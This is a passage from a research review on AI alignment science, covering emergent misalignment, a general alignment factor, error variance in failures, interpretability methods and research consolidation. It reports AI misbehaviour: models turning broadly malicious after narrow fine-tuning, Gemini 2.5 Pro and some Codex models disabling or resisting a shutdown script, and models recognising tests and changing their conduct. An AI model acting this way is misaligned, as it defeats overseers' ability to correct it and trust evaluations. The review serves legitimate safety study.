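The persona account therefore summarises known results well and has led to a practical safeguard, but it is less clear whether it is specific enough to be refuted. Flawed code could suggest a malicious programmer, an incompetent one or a sarcastic one, and the account doesn't predict which of these training will favour. Marks and colleagues also discuss mistakes that no person would make, such as ranking 9.11 above 9.9 despite advanced mathematical ability. They attribute these to the underlying model's limited ability to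 portray the character, much as an author who is bad at chess can't write convincing moves for a grandmaster. This is plausible, but almost any observation will fit the account if all behaviour that isn't human-like can be attributed to a poor portrayal.

Marks and colleagues made a testable prediction about training a chatbot to keep its instructions secret. A developer could train it either to deny knowing the instructions or to say that it can't reveal them. Denial would be a lie, so they predicted that training on it would make the Assistant more willing to lie in general.

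Marks and colleagues also describe a result that the Assistant's character alone does not explain. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in which a user flips a coin to choose between a harmless probability puzzle and a plan to poison a city's water. The model continued the user's text with "heads", which led to the puzzle, 88% of the time and with "tails" 1% of the time. The base model, which had not had the later training, gave each outcome a probability of around 50% in most versions of the experiment. The trained model's continuations followed the Assistant's preferences even though the user was speaking. Marks and colleagues suggest that the Assistant's traits may carry over to other characters, or that the model itself may have acquired preferences.

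If the second possibility is true, developers who understand only the Assistant could miss a danger. Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is and expect that much more reinforcement learning could make it less complete. A reader of *The persona selection model* on the forum LessWrong pointed to a forecast that training for agents will come to use more computing power than learning from text.

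### Testing the account against a rival

A rival explanation is that broad misalignment is a by-product of the weight changes that help with a narrow bad task. Nadaf compared the two explanations on a Qwen2.5 model with 14 billion weights. If the persona account is right, the relevant structure should exist before any training on the bad task.

Nadaf had the original model process the same answers twice, once after a description of the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a description of the speaker as cautious. Any difference in the activations on those answers therefore came from the description. In each of four subjects, these differences lay mainly in a small subspace, and the four subspaces had an average overlap of 0.51, compared with 0.0008 for random subspaces. The model already represented recklessness in a similar way whether the subject was medicine or code.

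Removing this structure from the activations throughout fine-tuning lowered misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing a random subspace of the same size made no difference. Adding the structure to the original model made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned. Spreading a fixed number of bad examples over four subjects also increased broad misalignment, as one would expect if varied misbehaviour is better evidence of bad character. These results favour the persona account, but the removal experiment is weaker evidence than it seems because it also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, so there may have been nothing to generalise.

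Two other predictions failed. In its strongest form, the account implies that a model's persona can change in some direction with almost no effect on the loss, which would explain why the persona shifts so easily. Nadaf found no such direction, and the loss was about seven times as curved along the persona directions as along random ones. The second failure is more serious because it concerns the evidence that first suggested the account. After fine-tuning on insecure code, between 1.8% and 5.2% of answers were misaligned, compared with between 4.5% and 8.0% when the same code came with the security-course explanation. The explanation did shift the first training step in the expected direction, but only slightly. These results come from one model, and the rates are low, so they do not overturn Betley and colleagues' result for GPT-4o, but they do show that changing the explanation is not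 a reliable safeguard in every model.

### Dependence on the training data

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute that there is a common cause. They fine-tuned models from several families on insecure code or bad advice, in 12 combinations, and tested them on 822 questions that people had asked chatbots. Before fine-tuning, they measured the distance between the original model's activations for each question and its average activations for the training data. Questions closer to the training data later drew more malicious answers, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and malice. They calculated this from averages over groups of up to 20 questions and reported the layer with the best result, so predictions for single questions would be less accurate. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also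 found that misalignment varied between questions and that activations from before fine-tuning could partly predict it.

The format of the training data mattered as well as its content. Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as computer functions that returned the advice, and rewrote insecure code as answers to people seeking advice. Such format changes reduced misalignment by 52.5% on average. They also re-examined the shared direction and found that, in one model, the directions for medical and financial advice had a similarity of 0.77, while those for medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04. Removing the medical direction from the model that had learned bad medical advice lowered its misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, but removing the insecure-code direction instead raised them to 15.3%. A developer who removed the shared direction as a general fix could therefore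 make a model worse.

Li and colleagues conclude that emergent misalignment is not a change of persona. When they told models to act evil, the models' malice hardly depended, on average, on how far the question was from the training data (mean correlation −0.08). But the correlation was −0.66 in one model and +0.69 in another, so the average is weak evidence of how an evil persona typically behaves.

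Supporters of the persona account could reply that characters also behave differently in different situations. Someone who gives reckless advice may still write careful code. But this reply makes the account harder to refute unless its supporters can predict how far a character's faults will extend. They could use distance from the training data to do this. The two explanations may be compatible, with the persona determining the kind of misbehaviour and the distance determining where it appears.

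Anders Woodruff reported in 2025 that training a model to profess unpopular tastes can also cause emergent misalignment, which is difficult to explain with any form of the persona account. One example in the version that Li and colleagues used expresses a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. In a Qwen model, the resulting direction had a similarity of 0.80 with the one for bad medical advice. Odd taste in music is poor evidence of malice, so it is hard to see how anyone could have predicted this result by asking what sort of person has such tastes.

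### A general factor of alignment

If failures have common causes, a model that avoids one well should tend to avoid others. In *Pressure Reveals Character*, Petrova and Burden (2026) tested 24 models from nine developers on 37 behaviours in 904 scenarios. In one scenario, a user with a flawed business plan mentions experience at a start-up accelerator, and the model passes if it maintains its criticism. An AI judge, Claude Opus 4.5, scored every response from 1 to 5.

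Petrova and Burden then calculated the first principal component, the weighted combination of behaviours on which the models differed most. It accounted for 60.2% of the variance, and the second component accounted for 7.8%. If the scores had been random, the first component would rarely have exceeded 14%, even with as few as 24 models. They compare the result to general intelligence in psychology, where people who do well on one kind of test tend to do well on others. If the pattern holds, evaluators could test a few behaviours and estimate the rest, and a model's general score might help predict failures that nobody has tested for.

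The exception was self-preservation, which had a correlation of −0.113 with the general factor. All the other behaviours correlated positively, up to 0.963 for strategic deception. Petrova and Burden suggest that the correlation is negative because pursuing goals persistently may conflict with accepting shutdown. But with only 24 models, −0.113 is too close to zero to show any conflict. It is also unclear what the negative value means. A high score on their scale means good handling, so models that did better overall would have handled self-preservation slightly worse, yet they also write that such models showed less self-preserving behaviour. It is safer to conclude that the general score is almost useless for predicting how a model handles self-preservation, which is a serious gap if resistance to shutdown is among the most dangerous failures.

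Petrova and Burden warn that the correlation might arise because developers apply similar training to many behaviours at once. Careful car makers fit both good brakes and good airbags, but improving the brakes does nothing for the airbags. General ability is another possible explanation. Among the 19 models with a score on an index of capabilities, that score had a correlation of 0.72 with the alignment factor, which corresponds to about 52% of the variance. The judge may contribute too. Its scores agreed well with those of human raters, with a correlation of 0.84, but its reasons often differed from theirs, especially for failures. If a model's general manner biased the judge in its favour, all 37 of the model's scores could rise together.

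Fine-tuning experiments are better evidence of a common cause, because researchers change one thing in a model and observe what else changes. They also suggest that a single factor leaves much unexplained. Wang and colleagues found that models trained on insecure code were more likely to mention a desire for control, while those trained on bad advice were more likely to give users harmful advice. No dictionary entry reproduced the full pattern of misbehaviour in any of these models.

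### Failures without a consistent aim

A common cause would be less useful if most failures were erratic. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ask whether AI systems fail by consistently pursuing the wrong outcome or by producing different outcomes each time. They give a model the same task at least 30 times and split its average error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

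Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, and variance measures how much its answers differ from one another. If the right answer is 10, a model that always answers 7 has a squared bias of 9 and no variance. A second model that answers 8, 8, 8 and 12 has an average of 9, so its squared bias is 1. Its variance is (1 + 1 + 1 + 9)/4 = 3, so its total error is 4. Hägele and colleagues call the share of the error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". It is 0% for the first model and 75% for the second, even though the second is more accurate. For multiple-choice questions, they use a similar split based on the probabilities that a model gives to the options.

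Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. Error-incoherence was higher on questions where the models reasoned longer or took more actions. Such questions are also harder, so they compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate but had clearly higher error-incoherence.

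Model size had a mixed effect. In the Qwen3 models, with up to 32 billion weights, larger models made more consistent errors on easy questions. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed the same or rose, though the trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small transformers to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curve. Larger transformers did better overall, but bias fell faster with size than variance did, so a larger share of the remaining error was incoherent. The researchers conclude that future failures may resemble industrial accidents more than the determined pursuit of a wrong goal, which would make research on reward hacking and badly chosen objectives relatively more important.

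The word "incoherence" caused much of the criticism. In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM objected that the technical measure has little to do with what people normally mean by the word. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, one of the paper's authors, accepted that a broken model that gives the same wrong answer to everything is perfectly coherent by this definition. A very capable model could also score as highly incoherent while hardly ever failing. In the discussion of that critique, one of the paper's authors suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name and agreed that some of the writing had overstated what the results imply for alignment.

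*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that a long chain of reasoning can make more of the options in a multiple-choice question look plausible than a short one can. The increase in error-incoherence with longer reasoning might then come from the questions rather than the models. Length alone also does not seem to be the cause, because when Hägele and colleagues allowed models to reason for longer, error-incoherence fell slightly in all of them except Claude Sonnet 4.

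### Can erratic failures have one cause?

Failures with high variance can still share a cause. Suppose a fine-tuned model gives a malicious answer to a question one time in five. If a malicious answer counts as 1 and an acceptable one as 0, the average is 0.2, the squared bias is 0.04 and the variance is 0.16. The failure is therefore 80% incoherent by Hägele and colleagues' measure, even though a single feature inside the model may control it.

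Hägele and colleagues suggest a more general cause, which is that random errors build up over a series of actions unless something corrects them. Whether this makes failures more incoherent depends on the other errors. Suppose a model misreads a task at the start, which gives it a squared bias of 4, and each step then adds an independent random error with a variance of 1. Variance makes up 20% of the error after one step and 80% after sixteen. Suppose instead that the model reads the task correctly, but each step adds a fixed error of 0.5 in the same direction as well as the random one. After T steps the variance is T and the squared bias is (0.5T)², so variance falls from 80% of the error after one step to 20% after sixteen.

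Small consistent errors overtake random ones in a long enough task. The measured errors fit the random pattern, but Hägele and colleagues chose tasks where they believed the training objective matched what people wanted. A model with a slight but steady tendency towards the wrong goal would make errors more like the consistent kind, and they agree that consistent errors could dominate if developers choose objectives badly.

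Even if accumulated noise explains many erratic failures, it would be a statistical principle that could help predict how often a model fails on long tasks, but not what the model will do when it fails. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that the measure combines at least three kinds of failure with different causes and remedies, so these failures may have no single explanation.

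Averaging several attempts reduces random errors, whatever their source. Hägele and colleagues averaged several of o4-mini's answers to each question and found that variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, while bias stayed the same. In the example with answers of 8, 8, 8 and 12, averaging four independent attempts would reduce the variance from 3 to 0.75 and the total error from 4 to 1.75. Averaging is practical for answering questions but seldom for agents, because an agent that has deleted a customer's files cannot try again.

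## How laboratories and the research community organise what they know

Developers have to decide whether to release a model before researchers have settled whether its possible failures share a cause. If the field had general principles, developers would probably use them to make these decisions. The tools developers rely on, and how researchers sort and check each other's findings, are therefore also evidence about whether the field can be reduced to a few principles.

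### Interpretability tools in system cards

Developers often publish a system card with a new model, a long report on what the model can do and how it behaved in tests. In the April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic covered the model's honesty, its possible underperformance on tests of dangerous abilities and its ability to hide a password, before turning to its internals. *White-Box Interpretability*, a set of notes on the card, describes two of the tools used to examine those internals. One was a sparse autoencoder, which Anthropic trained on a layer about two thirds of the way through the network. Its dictionary included entries labelled "strategic manipulation", "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing".

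The second tool, gradient attribution, estimates which of these entries affected what the model did. A common version multiplies an entry's activity by the rate at which a slight increase would change the output. If an entry has an activity of 3 and each extra unit would add 0.2 to the score of an action, its estimated contribution is 0.6. The estimate is wrong if the effect is not proportional to the activity, for instance because the first unit is enough to trigger the action.

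In November, Anthropic reported going further with Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed transcripts of the model's behaviour in tests, and a judge scored from 1 to 10 how much a given internal state had shaped the model's choices.

These tools are all meant to catch a model doing something its output does not reveal. The first two also share a loose theoretical assumption that a concept such as "avoiding suspicion" corresponds to a direction in activation space. But researchers cannot work out from this assumption which directions a particular model contains, how they affect its behaviour or how far to trust a readout. They have to establish all of that again for each model, so the assumption reduces very little in Friedman's sense.

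In 43% of the Mythos 5.2 transcripts, the judge gave a score of 6 or more for evaluation awareness, meaning that the model internally treated the situation as a test and let this affect a substantive choice. The figure for Claude Opus 5.5 was 36%. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objected that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of the size or direction of this awareness's effect on the model's behaviour. Readers therefore cannot tell from the 43% figure how much less to trust the tests. A theory connecting internal states to behaviour might supply the answer, but for now researchers have to change the state and observe how the behaviour changes.

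### Google DeepMind's pragmatic programme

Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing alignment tests unexpectedly fell to 0%, because the model had become much better at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers then used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction in the model's activations associated with evaluation awareness. When they subtracted that direction, the rate rose to about 8%.

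This became the main example in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, in which Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced in December 2025 that it had given up its ambition of fully reverse-engineering networks. The researchers at Anthropic had succeeded with a very incomplete understanding of the model, and sparse autoencoders had not beaten the simple direction despite years of investment. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, used the same case to argue for tying interpretability to measurable tasks. DeepMind's team acknowledges that the direction might also contain something related to misalignment, in which case subtracting it could have caused the bad behaviour instead of uncovering it. The team doubts this happened.

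Pragmatic interpretability, as the team defines it, starts from a goal that matters for the safety of future AI, such as finding a model's hidden aims. Researchers then choose a "proxy task" they can attempt on current models. For example, one group trains a secret goal into a model and a second group tries to discover it. Researchers try the simplest methods first, including ordinary prompting and reading the model's written reasoning, and develop new ones only if these fail.

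The team's disappointing results contributed a lot to the change. It spent much of 2024 improving sparse autoencoders, measuring progress by how accurately they rebuilt activations from a given number of dictionary entries. But nobody knew how accurate a dictionary had to be, or what a slightly better score would let anyone do. The team learned more from practical tasks. It had predicted that classifiers built on dictionary entries would handle unfamiliar data better, but this was mostly false. The dictionaries did help researchers discover things they had not thought to look for, such as entries that indicate whether a model knows any facts about a person or place.

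A case in which Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro resisted being shut down also persuaded the team that simple methods can achieve a lot. While the model was solving a series of maths problems, the researchers told it that it would shut down when it requested the next one, before finishing the set. Sometimes it disabled the shutdown script. The team read the model's written reasoning and concluded that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they added that shutdown took absolute priority, it always complied, and they never had to look inside the network. But another group, Palisade, later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted even with this clarification, so the explanation does not hold for all models.

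DeepMind's team infers from such results that networks generally have some legible structure, which accounts for the main factors behind their behaviour, and a long tail of messy rules of thumb that also contributes to performance. Interpretability's successes have come from the legible part, and the team is willing to ignore the rest or merely limit its effects. If so, a few principles might cover the legible part but never the whole network. That would be enough for many purposes, but a rare and dangerous behaviour could easily belong to the tail.

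The pragmatic programme also changes what kind of knowledge researchers accumulate. The team thinks that facts about today's models are seldom useful for safety in themselves, because future models will differ, and that most of the value lies in learning which methods work. "Try a simple direction before training an autoencoder" is one such lesson. It helps researchers decide what to try, but it doesn't explain the findings that led to it.

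*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a critical essay from 2026, argues that the two aims compete. Methods that look inside a model require more resources than methods that do not, and researchers who judge both by the same task will keep whichever does better, whether or not it produced any understanding. DeepMind's team has a partial answer, since a proxy task can itself test understanding. For example, researchers can use an explanation to predict that a small change to a prompt will stop a model from deceiving, then test the prediction by making the change. But such a task only rewards explaining a single case, and researchers don't score better for showing that twenty explanations are instances of one general explanation.

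One reader of the announcement was more hopeful, citing Kuhn's view that a paradigm wins acceptance by solving a few problems that researchers already consider urgent. Shared tasks could help a paradigm do this by giving rival approaches the same problems to solve. They would at least make it harder to justify continuing a programme using measures that only its supporters use.

### Short timelines and unforeseeable uses

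DeepMind's team wants its work to be useful within about ten years, and gives particular weight to the possibility that artificial general intelligence (AI able to do most of what people can) will arrive within two to five. It advises researchers to check after roughly two weeks whether an exploratory project is making progress. A critic replied in the comments on the announcement that such reasoning leads people away from important discoveries. The critic argued that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how mechanics or evolution would change the world, especially before they had worked out the theories, and might never have started if they had considered only plans likely to succeed within a decade.

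Others in the discussion answered that the vast majority of progress comes from modest improvements, which can substantially reduce the risk from AI. The critic did not deny that these improvements might reduce the risk, but thought that success without a principled understanding would depend on luck. DeepMind's team accepts that undirected research may produce the largest breakthroughs. Its members disagree about how much of it the field should do, but they suspect there is already too much, because many researchers enjoy it most.

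Newton and Darwin are weak evidence about what to fund, because they are famous for having succeeded. Physicists also pursued Thomson's knotted atoms out of curiosity, but learned little from them. Carnot is a more useful example, because he shows that a practical question, in his case about the efficiency of engines, can lead to a general principle. But about 26 years passed before Clausius and Thomson turned his answer into the laws of thermodynamics, far longer than DeepMind's team is prepared to wait.

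*What just happened?*, an essay on how alignment researchers contributed to the growth of AI, argues that judging research by its expected consequences is also dangerous because the future could go in many ways, so almost anyone can find a scenario in which their preferred project helps. One of its examples is WebGPT, an OpenAI project that taught a language model to browse the web. Some researchers regarded it as alignment work because a model that can look things up might be more honest. WebGPT became the direct predecessor of ChatGPT, which drew billions of dollars into AI development. The essay mainly criticises research that made AI more capable. Proxy tasks give some protection against such speculation because they can show that a method failed. They give less protection against choosing the wrong task, since the argument that a task matters for future AI relies on the same sort of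 speculation.

### The case for full understanding

A few days after DeepMind's announcement, Gao's *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) defended the aim of fully understanding how networks work. The essay gives the personal view of Gao, whose team at OpenAI had trained the weight-sparse language models. It compares pragmatic methods to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time. Each experiment yields a little information, and together they may leave a misleading picture. A proper debugger, which lets a programmer inspect everything as the program runs, can expose several false assumptions at once. This matters most when two explanations predict the same behaviour, as when a model behaves well either because it is aligned or because it is waiting for a better opportunity.

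Gao also expects future AI to look very different from current models. Developers who know why a safeguard works can better judge whether it will still work after a redesign than those who found it by trial and error, who may have no warning before it fails. This supports consolidation as well as detail, because knowledge that still applies after a redesign must be about something more general than one model's parts.

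Gao thinks researchers can measure progress towards full understanding even though nobody can define full understanding exactly. One way is to replace a model's activations with activations simulated from written explanations and check whether the model still works. Goodfire later ran a limited version of this test using neuron descriptions. Another way is to remove everything outside a proposed circuit. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest measures researchers can devise, so researchers use weaker measures and tighten them over time.

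Gao's evidence of progress comes from the sentences about John and Mary. In 2022, researchers traced how a GPT-2 model completes them to a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads. Each head has 64 channels, so the circuit has over 1,500, and the explanation left out the MLP layers. Gao's team has since explained behaviours of roughly similar complexity using about half a dozen channels and neurons. The comparison favours the newer work, as Gao partly concedes, because the team trained new models to be readable instead of explaining an existing one.

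Researchers have little incentive to meet stricter measures, because their results may look no more impressive than an older paper's. Gao wants the field to value rigour more. DeepMind's team instead wants to judge ambitious work by its practical payoffs, which would weaken that incentive further if the payoffs come only at the end.

A reader of Gao's essay doubted that the goal makes sense, arguing that no person could hold all the detail of a large model in mind. Answering one question at a time would not avoid this problem, because being certain of an answer requires showing that no hidden structure elsewhere in the model overturns it. The reader asked what would still separate this work from pragmatic interpretability if researchers settled for answers that are merely well supported. Another reader defended the ambitious programme, arguing that pragmatic methods are limited. Using a signal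 from inside a model to correct it encourages the model to hide that signal, and a deeper understanding might be harder to evade.

A mathematician raised a possibility that matters more for consolidation, which is that researchers might find a correct explanation for each small region of the data even though no single explanation covers all of it. The language models that do arithmetic with many overlapping rules of thumb may be an example. Complete reverse-engineering would then produce a collection of accurate local explanations, none of which could replace the others.

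### Counting agendas

Annual surveys give a rough idea of whether the field is converging. The first edition of one such survey, from 2023, opened with the complaint that the field had "nearly no ratchet". Researchers had no common knowledge of what others were doing, what they had abandoned and why, or which ideas were old ones under new names. Its editor, who signs as Gavin, added that the active research agendas had completely changed since he joined the field five years earlier. He included any agenda he had heard of that at least one person was working on, and expected the list to contain more than ten errors.

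*Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, the third edition of a review by Arb Research, organises around 800 links. The reviewers processed a year's alignment preprints and Alignment Forum posts, but they spent only about two hours on each entry and left out policy, security and misuse. The number of links is a poor guide to the number of separate ideas, since the review is partly a list of other lists.

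The two editions suggest more continuity than the complaint implies. In 2023, Gavin listed an Anthropic agenda called "externalised reasoning oversight", which meant having a model think in readable English and checking its reasoning for danger. The 2025 edition has a larger agenda for monitoring written reasoning, with much the same rationale. The 2023 edition also listed research on how to get useful work safely from a model that may be hostile, as a project of one organisation, Redwood Research, with perhaps ten people. Two years later, that entry also named Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute. The 2025 edition also added new agendas, including emergent misalignment.

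Arb Research also notes which long-standing problems each agenda is meant to solve. Nineteen of the agendas, ranging from removing dangerous knowledge to reverse engineering, address only seven problems between them. Ten of the nineteen address the same problem, that human values are fragile and hard to specify. This grouping classifies the agendas but does not yet unify them, because nobody can derive any of the ten, or predict which will work, from the statement that values are hard to specify.

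Within interpretability alone, Barez and colleagues distinguish six research orientations, each with its own goals and assumptions. They rate them as follows.

| Orientation | Main aim | Time to impact | Scalability | Robustness to deception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic | Useful safety measures without full understanding | Short | High | Medium |
| Ambitious | Complete causal understanding | Long | Low | High |
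| Developmental | Explaining how structure forms in training | Long | Low | Unknown |
| Across time | Predicting and steering training | Medium | Medium | Unknown |
| Introspective | Models that explain themselves | Medium | High | Low |
| Automated | Analysis at scale by machines | Short | Medium | Low |

No orientation rates high on both scalability and robustness to deception, though these ratings are judgements. A laboratory that wants both has to combine approaches, so it has a practical reason to keep several even if one is scientifically better. The orientations also overlap. For example, researchers who use a simple classifier on activations to detect problems early in training are working both pragmatically and across time.

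Researchers do not agree on what counts as mechanistic interpretability. In 2024, Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe distinguished four uses of "mechanistic". The narrowest technical use requires a claim about causes, while a broader one covers any study of a model's internals. The other two are cultural, with one referring to a particular community of researchers, many of them concerned with AI safety, and the other to interpretability research as a whole. Saphra and Wiegreffe traced the confusion to a divide between this community and an older one that studied language models within computational linguistics. DeepMind's team also finds no consensus on a definition and now describes its scope as "mechanistic OR interpretability", which includes using a model's internals without explaining anything and explaining a model without looking inside it. The loose terminology makes duplicated work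 more likely, because two communities can study the same thing under different names.

### Shared standards of method

Researchers can agree on how to test a theory even when they disagree about which theory is right. Barez and colleagues propose judging every interpretability claim on five dimensions. Attribution faithfulness is whether the parts of the model that a method credits for a behaviour affect it as much as the method indicates. Completeness is how much of the behaviour the explanation covers. Stability is whether the result survives changes that should not matter, such as a new random seed or a reworded prompt. Causal validity is whether the parts are necessary and sufficient for the behaviour. Human interpretability is whether the explanation helps people predict or repair the model.

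Most of these come with formulas. Let M be the model's performance on a task and S a proposed circuit. Then

necessity = 1 − M(without S)/M(whole model),

sufficiency = M(S alone)/M(whole model).

Suppose a model gets 90% of sentences right, 27% when researchers disable the circuit, and 72% when they disable everything else. The circuit's necessity is (90 − 27)/90 = 0.7 and its sufficiency is 72/90 = 0.8. A third score, specificity, compares the damage to this task with the damage to other tasks. If disabling the circuit also lowers the model's score by 7 points on one unrelated task and 20 on another, the specificity is 63/(63 + 7 + 20) = 0.7.

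Reporting all the scores matters because any one alone can be misleading. If a model has two circuits that can each do the whole job, each has a sufficiency of 1 and a necessity of 0. A paper that reported only one score could present the same circuit as the full explanation or as irrelevant. Barez and colleagues describe such selective reporting as a common fault, along with missing comparisons to simple methods. They admit that their formulas are not the only reasonable ones, that any pass mark would be somewhat arbitrary, and that testing all five dimensions may take too many resources in large studies.

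Hu and colleagues offer five principles, drawn from the history of neuroscience, for reasoning from observations to mechanisms. In research on evaluation awareness, roughly, researchers who find a direction that indicates whether a model suspects a test would first treat it as one hypothesis among several, since neurons or larger groups of components might explain the behaviour better. They should then check that the model uses the information, because a classifier can often read out information that the network doesn't use. If changing the direction alters the behaviour, they still have to find out what the direction does, and then how it depends on other components. Finally, they should look for what stays the same across training runs and models. At every step, the result may depend on how they measured it.

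An experiment on mice shows how the fourth step, from separate roles to organisation, can work. While a mouse waits to make a trained movement, neurons on both sides of a region at the front of its brain keep up activity that predicts the movement. When experimenters briefly silenced one side, its activity soon returned to the expected pattern, which on its own would have suggested that the region hardly mattered. When they silenced both sides, the activity did not recover before the wait ended. They concluded that either side can preserve the plan and restore it in the other.

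Such standards resemble Saltzer and Schroeder's rules for secure systems, which have guided designers for fifty years without any underlying theory. They could make the field's findings more reliable and easier to compare, but they apply mainly to one finding at a time. Barez and colleagues' stability scores are calculated by varying the method's settings and the wording of inputs, but not the model, and none of the five dimensions measures whether a result makes earlier results unnecessary. The search for what stays constant, in Hu and colleagues' last principle, comes closest to consolidating findings, but the principle gives researchers no way to tell in advance where to look.

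Barez and colleagues also mention a 2026 proposal by Lan and colleagues for a shared platform to track and audit claims across papers. This would more directly address the lack of a mechanism for accumulating findings. If researchers recorded the models on which each claim had held and failed, anyone looking for a general statement could see which findings it had to cover.

### Research done by AI

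AI systems may soon produce findings much faster than people can organise them. In September 2026, Anthropic estimated, using ratings by its own models, that Claude, under human supervision, had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate does not separate safety research from other AI research.

Parts of interpretability are easy to automate, since models can already write and test descriptions of features, as Goodfire's agents did for neurons. Barez and colleagues suggest that human experts check a random sample of these descriptions, perhaps 5%. For a dictionary with 34 million entries, like the one Anthropic trained in 2024, that would be 1.7 million descriptions. At one minute each, checking them would take about fourteen years of full-time work.

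Automation can also make errors harder to notice. Suppose three people check a description and each overlooks a certain kind of mistake 20% of the time. If they err independently, all three will miss it in 0.8% of cases. Three copies of the same model may overlook it in the same cases, so all three would miss it 20% of the time. Barez and colleagues warn that an explaining model can repeat one systematic error across every feature it describes, and that automated explanations can look rigorous and comprehensive when they are incomplete. If developers also use the results to improve the models that write the explanations, the errors could reinforce themselves.

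Whether researchers can keep up with the volume of results depends partly on how much effort reading takes. In their account of research debt, Olah and Carter write that researchers in a large field spend most of their effort understanding their colleagues. AI can reduce that effort by summarising papers, but if it also increases the number of papers tenfold, each one has to become ten times easier to understand to keep the total effort the same. Large fields were slow to adopt new central ideas even when people wrote all the papers.

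AI systems could also condense findings into general principles. The disputes about modular addition ended when researchers found a more general description and checked it against networks they could test exhaustively. An AI system could try thousands of such descriptions, and compact proofs would be a way to grade them without relying on anyone's taste. This would work best for behaviour that researchers can define precisely. They have no precise definition of deception or manipulation, so an AI system would have to optimise a cruder score for those.

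Mathematicians have already encountered the problem of getting answers without understanding them. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (September 2026), Terence Tao and 24 other Fields medalists accepted that AI can solve major problems but warned that solving them is only a proxy for understanding. Mathematicians can at least use computer-checked proofs to be sure a result is true before anyone understands it, but safety researchers rarely have that assurance. If an AI system found a change to a model's weights that removed all signs of evaluation awareness, researchers would still need to know whether it had removed the awareness or only the signs.

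Developers could instead reward AI researchers for explanations that help people, using the last of Barez and colleagues' dimensions. They would show people an explanation and measure how much better they then predicted a model's behaviour in new situations. Short statements that apply to many models should do well on this test because people can remember and reuse them. But the test would have to use models and situations that the AI system had not seen. Otherwise, the system could earn the same reward with a persuasive story about the cases it expected.
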